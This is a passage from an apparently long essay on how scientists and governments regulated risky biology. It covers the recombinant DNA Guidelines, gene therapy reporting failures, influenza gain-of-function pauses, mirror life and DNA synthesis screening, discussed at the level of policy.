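While UCSF was keeping its mistake quiet, politicians were deciding whether to trust scientists with the rules. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA research, later extended by four months. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, led the campaign. The council appointed a review board of citizens, none of them molecular biologists. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* records that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 the board concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, and in February the council voted unanimously to write almost all of its recommendations into law.

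The board reached much the same technical answer as the experts, which counts against the fear that lay people could not understand the subject. The ordinance applied to anyone doing the work within the city, including work without a federal grant, which NIH could not regulate.

Universities did not want different rules in every town. Harvard pressed for a federal standard, largely because of its friction with the city, and The Harvard Crimson described a House bill as a compromise between Harvard's position and the divided views of congressmen on whether federal law should override local rules. By March 1977 members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. People in Washington assumed that one would pass. Fredrickson recalls that opponents of the research also sought court injunctions to stop it altogether.

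No bill became law. Cook-Deegan gives several reasons: RAC was operating and had added non-scientists, evidence was accumulating that the danger was small, cloned genes for insulin and growth hormone made the benefits concrete, and microbiologists lobbied hard. He also suspects that Congress might have passed a stricter and more centralised law if news of the UCSF breach had come out in the spring of 1977, when the bills most threatened NIH. If he is right, the six-month delay in that news helped self-regulation survive.

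The threat of legislation helped NIH while it lasted. Fredrickson could tell scientists who resented RAC to consider what Congress had in mind. Although the bills failed, they may have helped secure compliance by making NIH's rules look milder. Fredrickson estimated that the issue took up at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978.

### Did loosening save the rules or empty them?

The 1976 rules restricted the experiments that could measure the hazard, so NIH ran a worst-case experiment itself in a maximum-containment laboratory. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can give them tumours, into weakened *E. coli*. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and none became infected. In a companion test that used a bacterial virus to carry the DNA, some preparations with two copies of the polyoma DNA joined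 end to end infected mice when injected, but far less readily than polyoma itself.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Volunteers had swallowed the laboratory strain K12, which mostly died out within days. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in gut infections agreed that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to make K12 capable of causing an epidemic. Researchers also showed that bacteria could exchange and join DNA without human help, so some of the feared combinations were probably not new. The evidence was good for K12 but weaker for other hosts, and the polyoma experiment tested only one virus in one animal.

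NIH issued its first major revision in December 1978, exempting some experiments and lowering the containment required for many others. In 1980 it moved most work in K12 to the lowest containment level. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of those who had first urged caution, worried that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly and that RAC was coming to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organisers of Asilomar supported proposals to abolish RAC and make the Guidelines voluntary. NIH instead loosened the Guidelines further but kept RAC and the obligation to comply. Walters writes that by about 1982 local institutions had taken over most of the remaining oversight.

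After the revisions, most experiments needed only ordinary good practice. Strict containment for harmless work would probably not have lasted, although a critic could say that relaxing the rules left them with little content. Cook-Deegan argues that scientists would have broken the rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect, and the pBR322 episode supports him. The Guidelines also meet the tests of a durable rule, because a named body revised them, laboratories followed the revisions, and they outlasted their founders. They survived mainly as a procedure, in which someone other than the experimenter had to consider the risk and NIH could tighten the rules again.

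Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, credit the Guidelines with four decades of successful self-regulation. The system did last that long, but it is less clear that it kept research safe. The hazard seems to have been much smaller than people feared in 1975, so lax rules might have produced the same safety record.

### Gene therapy and the missing reports

After the Cline affair and a report by a presidential commission, RAC extended its review procedure to experiments that put genes into patients. Its working group drew up more than a hundred questions for researchers to answer, and by December 1996 the committee had considered 149 proposals in public. Cook-Deegan considers this the best model of national review the country had, but notes that it came about almost by accident, since RAC had authority over gene therapy only because the experiments happened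 to use recombinant DNA.

The FDA reviewed the same experiments as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), but in private. In 1996 Harold Varmus, then NIH director, called the double review redundant and proposed to dismantle RAC. After protests, NIH kept the committee but cut it from 25 members to 15 and limited it largely to novel cases and public discussion.

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers had used an adenovirus, a type of cold virus, to carry the gene. NIH rules already required investigators to report serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, immediately. When NIH asked for the records of other trials that used adenoviruses, it received reports of 691 serious adverse events. Investigators had reported only 39 of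 them, about 6%, as the rules required. Many of the events may have come from the patients' illnesses rather than the treatment, but without the reports NIH could not look for a pattern.

The missing reports are stronger evidence about compliance than the few known breaches, because someone went back and counted them. Investigators had reasons not to report to NIH. Those reports could become public, while reports to the FDA generally remained confidential, and nobody at NIH had been checking whether reports arrived. The FDA, rather than NIH, halted the Pennsylvania institute's gene therapy trials in January 2000, using its legal power over human trials, which applied regardless of who funded them.

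### The Guidelines in 2025 and 2026

NIH gave up most of its role in overseeing gene therapy trials in 2019, when it amended the Guidelines to end its separate review and reporting requirements and left the trials to the FDA. It had proposed streamlining the Guidelines in August 2018. The rules for laboratory work stayed in place but remained hard to enforce. The Intercept (2022) obtained 18 years of incident reports to NIH, which described hundreds of accidents. In one, a graduate student at Washington University caught chikungunya, a painful viral disease, from a needle prick. The reports show that institutions tell NIH about many accidents, but not what share of accidents they report. When asked about cutting off funds, Jessica Tucker of NIH's science policy office told The Intercept, "We want to be cautious about when we use that stick."

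NIH is understandably cautious about using its main penalty, ending a grant, because this punishes students and patients along with the person at fault. But laboratories that do not expect NIH to use the penalty have less reason to fear it. It could also be unclear which research NIH oversaw. In 2022 a Boston University team made a hybrid coronavirus without telling the NIH institute that supported some of its work. Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus* reports that the team's director saw no duty to tell the institute because NIH money had not paid for that part, and that NIH was examining whether the research fell under its oversight.

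NIH has since made biosafety oversight more public. Biosafety committees must post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025, and NIH also decided to publish their membership lists, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. In September 2025 the agency began a complete rewrite of its biosafety rules, and on 19 August 2026 it published a draft replacement for the Guidelines in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

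The Guidelines apply to a technique, so they can require review of a harmless modified bacterium while leaving out a dangerous natural one. The draft policy would instead cover natural germs that cause human disease, genetically modified organisms other than plants, toxins and prions, whenever the research poses a known or potential risk to human health. One or a few members of a local committee could approve lower-risk work on its behalf. NIH would decide on the least familiar agents and on first requests to lower containment for the most dangerous. A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that the agency would no longer approve every reduction in containment and that local committees would take over some of those decisions.

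Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours, submit a full report within 30 days, and post incident reports online, including those too minor to send to NIH. They could also report near misses confidentially to a new data centre. NIH promises not to use those reports for enforcement unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. NIH would give up some chances to punish institutions in order to get information they might otherwise withhold, which is sensible after the experience with gene therapy.

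The penalty for a breach would still be financial. NIH could add conditions to a grant or terminate it. The policy would apply to all biomedical research at any institution that receives NIH money, regardless of who funds the experiment, which would settle disputes like the one in Boston. Companies and private institutes with no NIH funding would still be free to ignore the rules, though NIH encourages them to comply. Biosafety Now, a campaign group, asked for universal coverage and for the policy to become law, according to a meeting summary by NIH (2026). NIH cannot provide either without Congress because it acts through its grants.

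Comments on the draft policy closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for the autumn. Under the draft, the policy takes effect six months after it is published, so the Guidelines will remain in force until at least the spring of 2027.

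## Two later pauses in biology: transmissible influenza and mirror life

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off their agenda, but influenza researchers could not avoid the subject in late 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between mammals, which it rarely does in nature. Both teams had papers awaiting publication. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, so an escape of the altered virus might start a deadly pandemic, and the papers might help someone start one deliberately.

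### The influenza pause of 2012

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, urged the teams to leave key details out of their papers. According to Canadian Poultry's *Scientists Behind Lab Bred Bird Flu Suspend Research For 60 Days*, the teams reluctantly agreed, on condition that the government set up a way to give the details to scientists who needed them.

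On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and nearly three dozen colleagues announced a 60-day pause. It covered experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and further work with strains that were already more transmissible (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). Paul Keim, the advisory board's chair, had promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka (CIDRAP, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*). Grady knew of only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, the recombinant DNA moratorium that began in 1974 (*Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, 2012).

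The argument over publication ended first. Supporters of full publication thought that people monitoring wild bird flu needed the details, and nobody had a workable system for deciding who else could see them. Opponents replied that publication could not be undone. In March the advisory board read revised manuscripts and changed its advice to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

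The pause on experiments lasted much longer than 60 days because the researchers extended it while national authorities reviewed safety conditions. Dutch advisers considered an enhanced version of the second-highest containment level adequate, but Canada's public health agency required the highest. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued that the studies were essential for preparing for a pandemic and that anyone with approval from their government and institution should resume.

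In January 2013, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared the moratorium over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, because countries had met its aims or were close to doing so. Researchers in the United States, and those elsewhere with US funding, still could not resume because the US government had not settled its conditions. Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, the influenza researchers wrote no common rule on containment. They stopped work while they waited for governments to decide, then ended the pause themselves when they judged they had waited long enough.

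### Why governments took over, and kept starting again

Public agencies paid for much of the research, so they could control it without a new law. They gained a reason to do so in the summer of 2014, when a mistake at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox virus on the NIH campus. The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, called for a halt to creating germs that could cause a pandemic until someone had properly weighed the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could do such work safely and needed it to understand disease.

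In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. At first the pause also covered projects to develop laboratory animals that could catch MERS. Other scientists wanted these animals for testing drugs and vaccines, and NIH later exempted several of the projects.

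The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review framework. A funder such as NIH would refer any proposal it reasonably expected to produce an enhanced pandemic germ, and a departmental committee would review the proposal before it was funded. The committee reviewed three projects in the framework's first five years. Perhaps few proposals qualified, or researchers avoided work that would. Critics suspected that funders were referring too few proposals, but outsiders could not check because they did not see the ones funders had decided not to refer.

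In May 2024 the government combined this framework with older policies on research that others could misuse, and gave institutions a year to prepare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had prepared by the time President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reported that Trump also cut off federal funding for gain-of-function research in the meantime and implied that such research could have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused researchers of using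 "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to evade oversight.

The deadline passed in September without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that the White House had no practical reason for missing it. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it eight days later, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

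The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The definition covers research that has any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ easier to transmit or harder to treat, and that could seriously harm society. Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal fits the definition. A single national body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, must review any project that might produce one of the outcomes before an agency can fund it. Researchers who find that their work may fit the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants immediately and their eligibility for federal life-science money for up to five years.

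The policy also lets the review body randomly audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project poses no such risk. This may be its most useful provision, because a random audit can catch a false declaration that nobody has complained about. The known breaches of the NIH Guidelines were discovered largely through rumour and reporters.

The seven outcomes are nearly identical to seven in a 2012 US policy. Over fourteen years of revisions, officials kept much the same description of dangerous research but changed which germs it covered, who made the decision and the penalties for a breach. They made these changes partly because each earlier policy relied heavily on scientists or funders with an interest in the research to judge whether it needed review, and the pandemic made their judgement a political issue. A new administration could also replace any of the policies without asking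 Congress, because they were all executive measures.

The 2026 policy shares the second weakness and some of the first. Researchers must still make the first judgment about whether harm to society "could" follow. Institutions that take no federal money can ignore the policy, though this may count against them if they later apply for federal funding. According to a footnote, stopping all such work would require legislation. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their instructions and the review body is in place. The policy's last deadline is in January 2027. Some of the suspended projects may turn out to be acceptable.

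So far the results have been poor both for researchers, who have lost years to pauses with no fixed end, and for people who wanted tighter limits, who got a committee that reviewed almost nothing. The current penalties are heavier than any NIH used for recombinant DNA research, but no version of the policy has lasted long enough to show whether officials will impose them.

### A warning about an organism that does not exist

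Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Living things build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, along with its other handed molecules. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

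Chemists warned in 1992 that normal life would be unable to attack a mirror organism, but the prospect seemed too remote to worry about. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 workshop where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists picked mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. The foundation then made two grants, totalling nearly $4 million, for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

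Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist outside these projects, raised the alarm. He was studying biological risks with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the danger. It came to include Glass and Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared one of the 2019 grants. They had already started work on a mirror cell, as they recount in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*.

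In December 2024 the group published its warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). It argued that immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape and might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to eat it. The 38 authors, most of whom had been sceptical at first, could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plants and animals, including people.

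They recommended that nobody create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence of safety emerges, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

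Adamala and her colleagues rejected the Asilomar solution of using weakened bacteria, because someone could remove the safeguards from a mirror bacterium or use the same method to make one without them.

### Meetings, funders and a footnote

Some of the authors founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that has organised or supported much of the discussion since. At the Spirit of Asilomar conference in February 2025, participants signed a statement that mirror life should not be created without convincing evidence that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings at the Institut Pasteur, in Manchester and at the US National Academies followed. Another meeting, on biosafety and governance, drew more than 125 people, most of them online, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

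UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers proposed an international forum to define "red lines", according to United Nations University. Neither body can force laboratories to comply. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium of their own (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

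Funders have done more. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy made a similar commitment in November 2025. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, took a smaller step by adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

The US government made the most important commitment in July 2026, in a footnote to its gain-of-function policy. The footnote classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that cannot receive federal funding. Seven years earlier, the government had funded work towards mirror cells. The ban depends on the policy staying in force, and the previous policies did not last long.

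### The dissenters and the mirror ribosome

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, is the most detailed critic. Zhu (2025) wrote in *Nature* that creating a mirror organism is far beyond present science and that restricting basic research now would be premature. His group took nearly four years to synthesise one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a living cell would need hundreds to thousands of different components, correctly assembled. He proposed waiting until someone has assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He thinks regulators would still have time to act then, because building the mirror version would be much harder.

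Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. He told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" in the wild. Other critics point out that some sugars on cell surfaces already occur in both mirror-image forms, and that immune systems can recognise both.

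Laboratories could test some of this without making a mirror organism, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Fady's centre has listed such experiments. Its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence on immune defences is less certain. A definitive test would require the organism that scientists have warned against making, so nobody can run an equivalent of NIH's worst-case experiment with mice.

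The two sides come closest to a practical conflict over the ribosome, the structure in a cell that assembles proteins. Adamala would stop before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016 and expects it to speed up drug discovery greatly. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a record of the September 2025 workshop, lists Ellington among the dissenters on risk but also credits him with suggesting that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Fady would accept mirror ribosomes in a test tube if researchers never put one into a cell.

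### Giving up a project before it succeeds

When Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to pause, they had already completed experiments, and they had papers in press and virus strains in their freezers. The scientists who renounced mirror life gave up only a long-term ambition and, in a few cases, early work towards it. Having less to give up made agreement much easier. They could also argue that little would be lost, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

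Acting early has practical advantages. A funder can refuse an application more easily than it can end a project that employs people, and no company yet depends on selling products made by mirror organisms. The scientists who issued the warning also had time to consult immunologists and ecologists before anyone had to decide about a particular experiment. The influenza researchers paused after the strains existed, when the remaining choices were whether to publish and whether to continue.

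The agreement is also weak evidence of restraint because it was easy to reach. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found no research group known to be trying to create a mirror organism, but nobody could finish one soon even without the warning, so compliance has not been tested. The ribosome is a better test because heeding the warning would mean giving up years of work and a possible medical benefit, and scientists have not agreed on that case.

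No one has settled who would watch for a breach, either. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe finds that scientists and officials tend to think self-regulation is enough until they work through scenarios such as covert research or an arms race. Many then think existing controls are too weak. She wants them to agree now on which developments should trigger action and who is responsible for spotting them. An American funding ban would not apply to laboratories in China or to privately funded ones in the United States. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore recommends that Washington start with the other scientific powers, especially China, and do so openly, because the materials and skills are already available around the world.

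## How DNA synthesis companies agreed to screen orders, and whether it works

Funding bans do not apply to private laboratories, but these laboratories may still have to buy DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can therefore notice work that no funder or university committee would see. These companies began screening orders before any government asked them to, and in 2009 they produced two competing codes for screening. The codes bound only the companies that signed them, and competitors that did not screen orders saved money.

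### What the companies sell and what they check

A gene synthesis company builds DNA from chemical ingredients, to a sequence the customer supplies. *Double-Edged DNA*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology written soon after the two codes appeared, describes a typical order. A researcher enters a gene's sequence on the company's website and pays, often by credit card. The company makes the strand, confirms its sequence, inserts it into a loop of DNA that bacteria can copy, and ships the result by express mail. About 50 companies sold gene-length DNA at the time, most of them in the United States, Germany and China. Most other vendors sold only short single strands, called oligonucleotides. Some manufacturers now also sell benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

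Customers mostly use this DNA to study cells or develop vaccines and drugs. The worry dates from 2002, when researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from published sequence data and DNA that anyone could buy. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) note in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that virologists were not surprised, since others had done much of the groundwork twenty years earlier. But policymakers now had to consider that someone might make a virus without having a sample of it.

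Screening has two parts. In sequence screening, software compares the order with databases of genes from dangerous germs and genes for toxins. If it finds a close match, called a hit, a specialist usually decides whether the match matters. In customer screening, the company confirms who the buyer is and where they work. If the sequence is worrying, the company also asks what the DNA is for and checks whether the answer fits the buyer's job.

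Software alone raises too many false alarms because harmless microbes share many ordinary genes with dangerous ones. Even a correct match usually has an innocent explanation. In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory ordered about 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, a haemorrhagic fever virus discovered only the year before. Blue Heron Biotechnology, an American company that had screened orders since the anthrax attacks of 2001, concluded that the laboratory probably wanted to develop a vaccine, and filled the order. By then, Blue Heron had found many sequences from dangerous germs but no customer with malicious intent. Screening may have deterred such customers, or there may have been hardly any to deter.

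### Two codes in one month

The companies had their own reasons to organise. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to make the smallpox virus without authorisation, with prison terms of 25 years to life. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the related virus in smallpox vaccine, and suppliers feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a tiny piece of smallpox DNA, which scientists had helped choose to minimise the hazard. The newspaper revealed that many companies did not screen every order.

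That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis. They wanted to prevent misuse and to influence regulation before a disaster happened or a badly drafted law passed. They set up a way with the FBI to report suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the panel that later reviewed the influenza papers, recommended that the US government make screening compulsory. Officials chose to write voluntary guidance instead. They thought guidance would be easier to update as the technology changed, and they worried that binding rules would slow research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage against foreign ones.

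Five German companies founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in April 2007. Its members agreed not to compete on biosecurity, and by mid-2008 they were circulating a draft code for comment. Under the code, software would compare each order with GenBank, NIH's public database of DNA sequences, and a molecular biologist or similar expert would assess any worrying match. If the expert confirmed a risk, the company could fill the order only for a legitimate customer who could show the research was benevolent, according to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*.

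In mid-2009 the two largest DNA suppliers, DNA2.0 in California and GeneArt in Germany, proposed screening orders without experts, who were expensive at a time when the price of DNA was falling. Software would check orders against a list of dangerous sequences that the companies would update frequently. This would be faster and cheaper than what many companies already did, but less thorough.

*Nature* called the dispute a standards war. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped write the IASB code, told the journal that one company with a lower standard "can drag the industry down to a lower level". Maurer favoured one side, but his argument is sound. A company that pays for experts has to charge more or accept a smaller profit than a competitor that relies on software, and most customers gain nothing from the extra care. Other companies also resisted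 the proposal, and by September DNA2.0 and GeneArt had dropped it.

The IASB finished its code on 3 November 2009 at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All five members adopted it, and a Shanghai company, Generay Biotech, soon followed. Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reports that GeneArt and Blue Heron did not sign, although both said their own practices differed little from the code. They objected that the code left important technical decisions to an expert group that would not answer to the companies. John Mulligan of Blue Heron said companies might sign different documents with much the same content.

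Sixteen days later, Blue Heron, GeneArt, DNA2.0, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and their own protocol. Mulligan had been right about the content, because the IGSC protocol also required a human expert to review hits, even though two of the five companies had earlier tried to remove that step.

In IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the founders claimed to represent about 80% of worldwide gene synthesis capacity. *Double-Edged DNA* puts their share of the global market at more than 80%. These are different measures, because capacity is how much a company could make rather than how much it sells. Both refer to gene synthesis, so they leave out the many vendors that sold only short strands.

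Press criticism and resistance from other companies probably did most to defeat the cheaper method. Governments also mattered, although they had not yet issued any rules. Officials from the FBI and the State Department attended the November meeting, where the State Department's Robert Mikulak said that a single code would help persuade other countries to follow. The US government published its own draft guidance eight days after IGSC launched.

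The IASB had hoped that customers would enforce its code. Companies that followed the code would receive a seal to show on their websites. Since big pharmaceutical firms were unlikely to trust a seal alone, the association planned to certify suppliers every year and was considering testing them with fake orders. Scientific societies and major customers could then refuse to buy from companies that did not screen. An editorial in *Nature* warned that this pressure from customers was "just a hope". The IGSC relied less on it because its members already had most of the business.

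The IASB had drafted its code in the open, while the large companies wrote theirs in secret and kept control of future changes. Smaller firms feared that IGSC would ignore their interests. Slides by the IASB's Staehler (2013) still described the two codes as nearly identical in content and IGSC as closed. IGSC's code nevertheless came to play the larger role. IGSC kept revising its protocol, and in 2022 California passed a law directing its state universities to consider IGSC's criteria when buying synthetic DNA.

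### What IGSC asks of its members

Each IGSC member agrees to compare the complete sequence of every gene order with the consortium's Regulated Pathogen Database and at least one large public database. Members also check the proteins the DNA could produce. An expert reviews any hit and accepts the order, rejects it or investigates the customer further. Members keep their records for eight years, the time limit for prosecuting the relevant crimes in the United States. They may refuse any order and notify the authorities.

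IGSC has updated its protocol three times. The 2017 update required annual additions to the database and limited genes from regulated germs and toxins to legitimate laboratories in government, universities, nonprofit institutes and industry. The 2020 update recommended screening large mixtures of short strands. The September 2024 update brought the protocol closer to new US rules and barred members from selling DNA from regulated germs to resellers unless the resellers identified the final users and showed that those users complied. IGSC has therefore maintained the rule for 17 years and revised it as the technology changed, which the volunteer consortium of 2006 did not manage to do.

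It is harder to tell whether members follow the protocol. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019), written by two employees of Twist Bioscience, an IGSC member, describes how companies join. Applicants get help building a screening system and must try it on a set of test sequences. The paper doesn't mention repeating this test for existing members. It recommends regular red teaming, in which companies ask skilled outsiders to try to defeat their screening. Twist had done this and shared the results with other members. The paper also notes that another researcher had already called for regular tests or outside audits.

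Each company keeps the details of its software private, so members cannot easily judge one another's screening. The protocol's five core components set out what a company may do about a suspicious customer but include no penalty for a member that fails to screen. IGSC is also a trade body that promotes gene synthesis, so it has little reason to publicise a member's failure.

Public penalties could also create a security risk. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says that one goal of Sentinel Bio, a funder of work on biological security, is to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal cannot easily identify which suppliers might let an order through. Publishing a list of companies that had failed a test would put pressure on them to improve, but until they did, criminals could use the list to choose a supplier. Confidential reports to a regulator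 would avoid this problem, but a voluntary consortium has no regulator to report to.

IGSC members warn one another about orders that cause significant concern, to prevent "venue shopping", in which a buyer refused by one company tries another. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), preventing venue shopping is one purpose of IGSC's common standard. But the warnings go only to members, so they cannot stop a refused buyer from going to a company outside IGSC.

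Experts also disagree about which sequences are dangerous, especially when nobody knows what a gene does. An IGSC working group published a plan for a shared set of test sequences in 2024, then became a separate organisation, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium. According to Epstein and colleagues, the consortium had issued neither a test set nor a standard by June 2026. Without a shared standard, a company cannot be sure whether it is asking customers too few questions, and if it asks too many, it risks losing legitimate customers to a less cautious competitor.

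### Who pays and who stays outside

IGSC members pay for their own screening. Diggans and Leproust explain that as companies make more DNA and its price falls, the cost of screening stays relatively fixed, so it makes up more of the price. Interpreting hits generally takes someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics. Checks on customers also produce false alarms that staff have to clear by hand, while buyers expect quick delivery. They conclude that for companies with low volumes or thin margins, the economics "strongly dis-incentivize screening", even with IGSC's help.

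Twist would benefit if its competitors had to pay the same costs, but other evidence supports the complaint. When the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked for comments on its guidance in 2020, respondents said that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of short DNA and that too few experts could evaluate the results.

Free software has reduced some of the work of screening. SecureDNA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, automates sequence screening. It encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences, which protects the customer's trade secrets and keeps anyone from copying the list. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which launched in 2024, offers open-source screening software. A company that uses either tool still needs people to question customers.

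Companies also have reasons to screen even when no rule requires it. They could be liable for supplying DNA that the law already controls, and a disaster that investigators traced to mail-order DNA would hurt the whole industry. But a company that does not screen still benefits from the industry's good name without spending money on screening.

Estimates of coverage vary because they measure different things. In 2013 the IASB's Staehler claimed that the two codes covered at least 13 companies and over 90% of world production, but not research institutes that made their own genes. Two years later the J. Craig Venter Institute found that voluntary compliance with the US guidance was pervasive. Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. These figures are compatible if a few large companies make most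 of the DNA and many small ones do not screen. Share of production is a good measure of how many ordinary orders get checked, but a criminal could still order from any company that does not screen carefully.

Screening also varies among the companies that do it. In 2024 Kane and Parker interviewed 18 of them and found that the companies treated every purchase as potentially dangerous until they had checked it. But the sensitivity of their methods and the way they monitored their own performance differed widely, which Kane and Parker attributed to a lack of standardised oversight. Companies willing to discuss their security with researchers may well be more careful than average.

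### The test of 38 suppliers

Surveys rely on what companies report about themselves. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who raised the alarm about mirror life, and two colleagues, Edison and Toner, instead placed orders and published the results in May 2024. The orders concerned the 1918 influenza virus, which US law controls. According to Epstein and colleagues, 36 of the 38 companies supplied DNA from which someone could have reconstructed the virus's genome. Twelve of the 38 belonged to IGSC, so at least ten IGSC members supplied the DNA.

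IGSC called the study misleading, arguing that the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. This objection is serious because the protocol allows members to sell even regulated genes to legitimate laboratories, and MIT's clearly qualify. A company that recognised the risk, checked the buyer and shipped the order would have followed the rules but still counted as a failure in the study.

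The objection is only a partial defense of the companies. If they relied on MIT's reputation, their protection depended heavily on trusting the customer, and the test gives no reason to think the sequence checks would have stopped a buyer with borrowed or faked credentials. Outsiders also can't verify IGSC's claim that its members noticed what they were selling, because screening records are private. Using an unknown buyer would have made the test more informative but harder to run responsibly.

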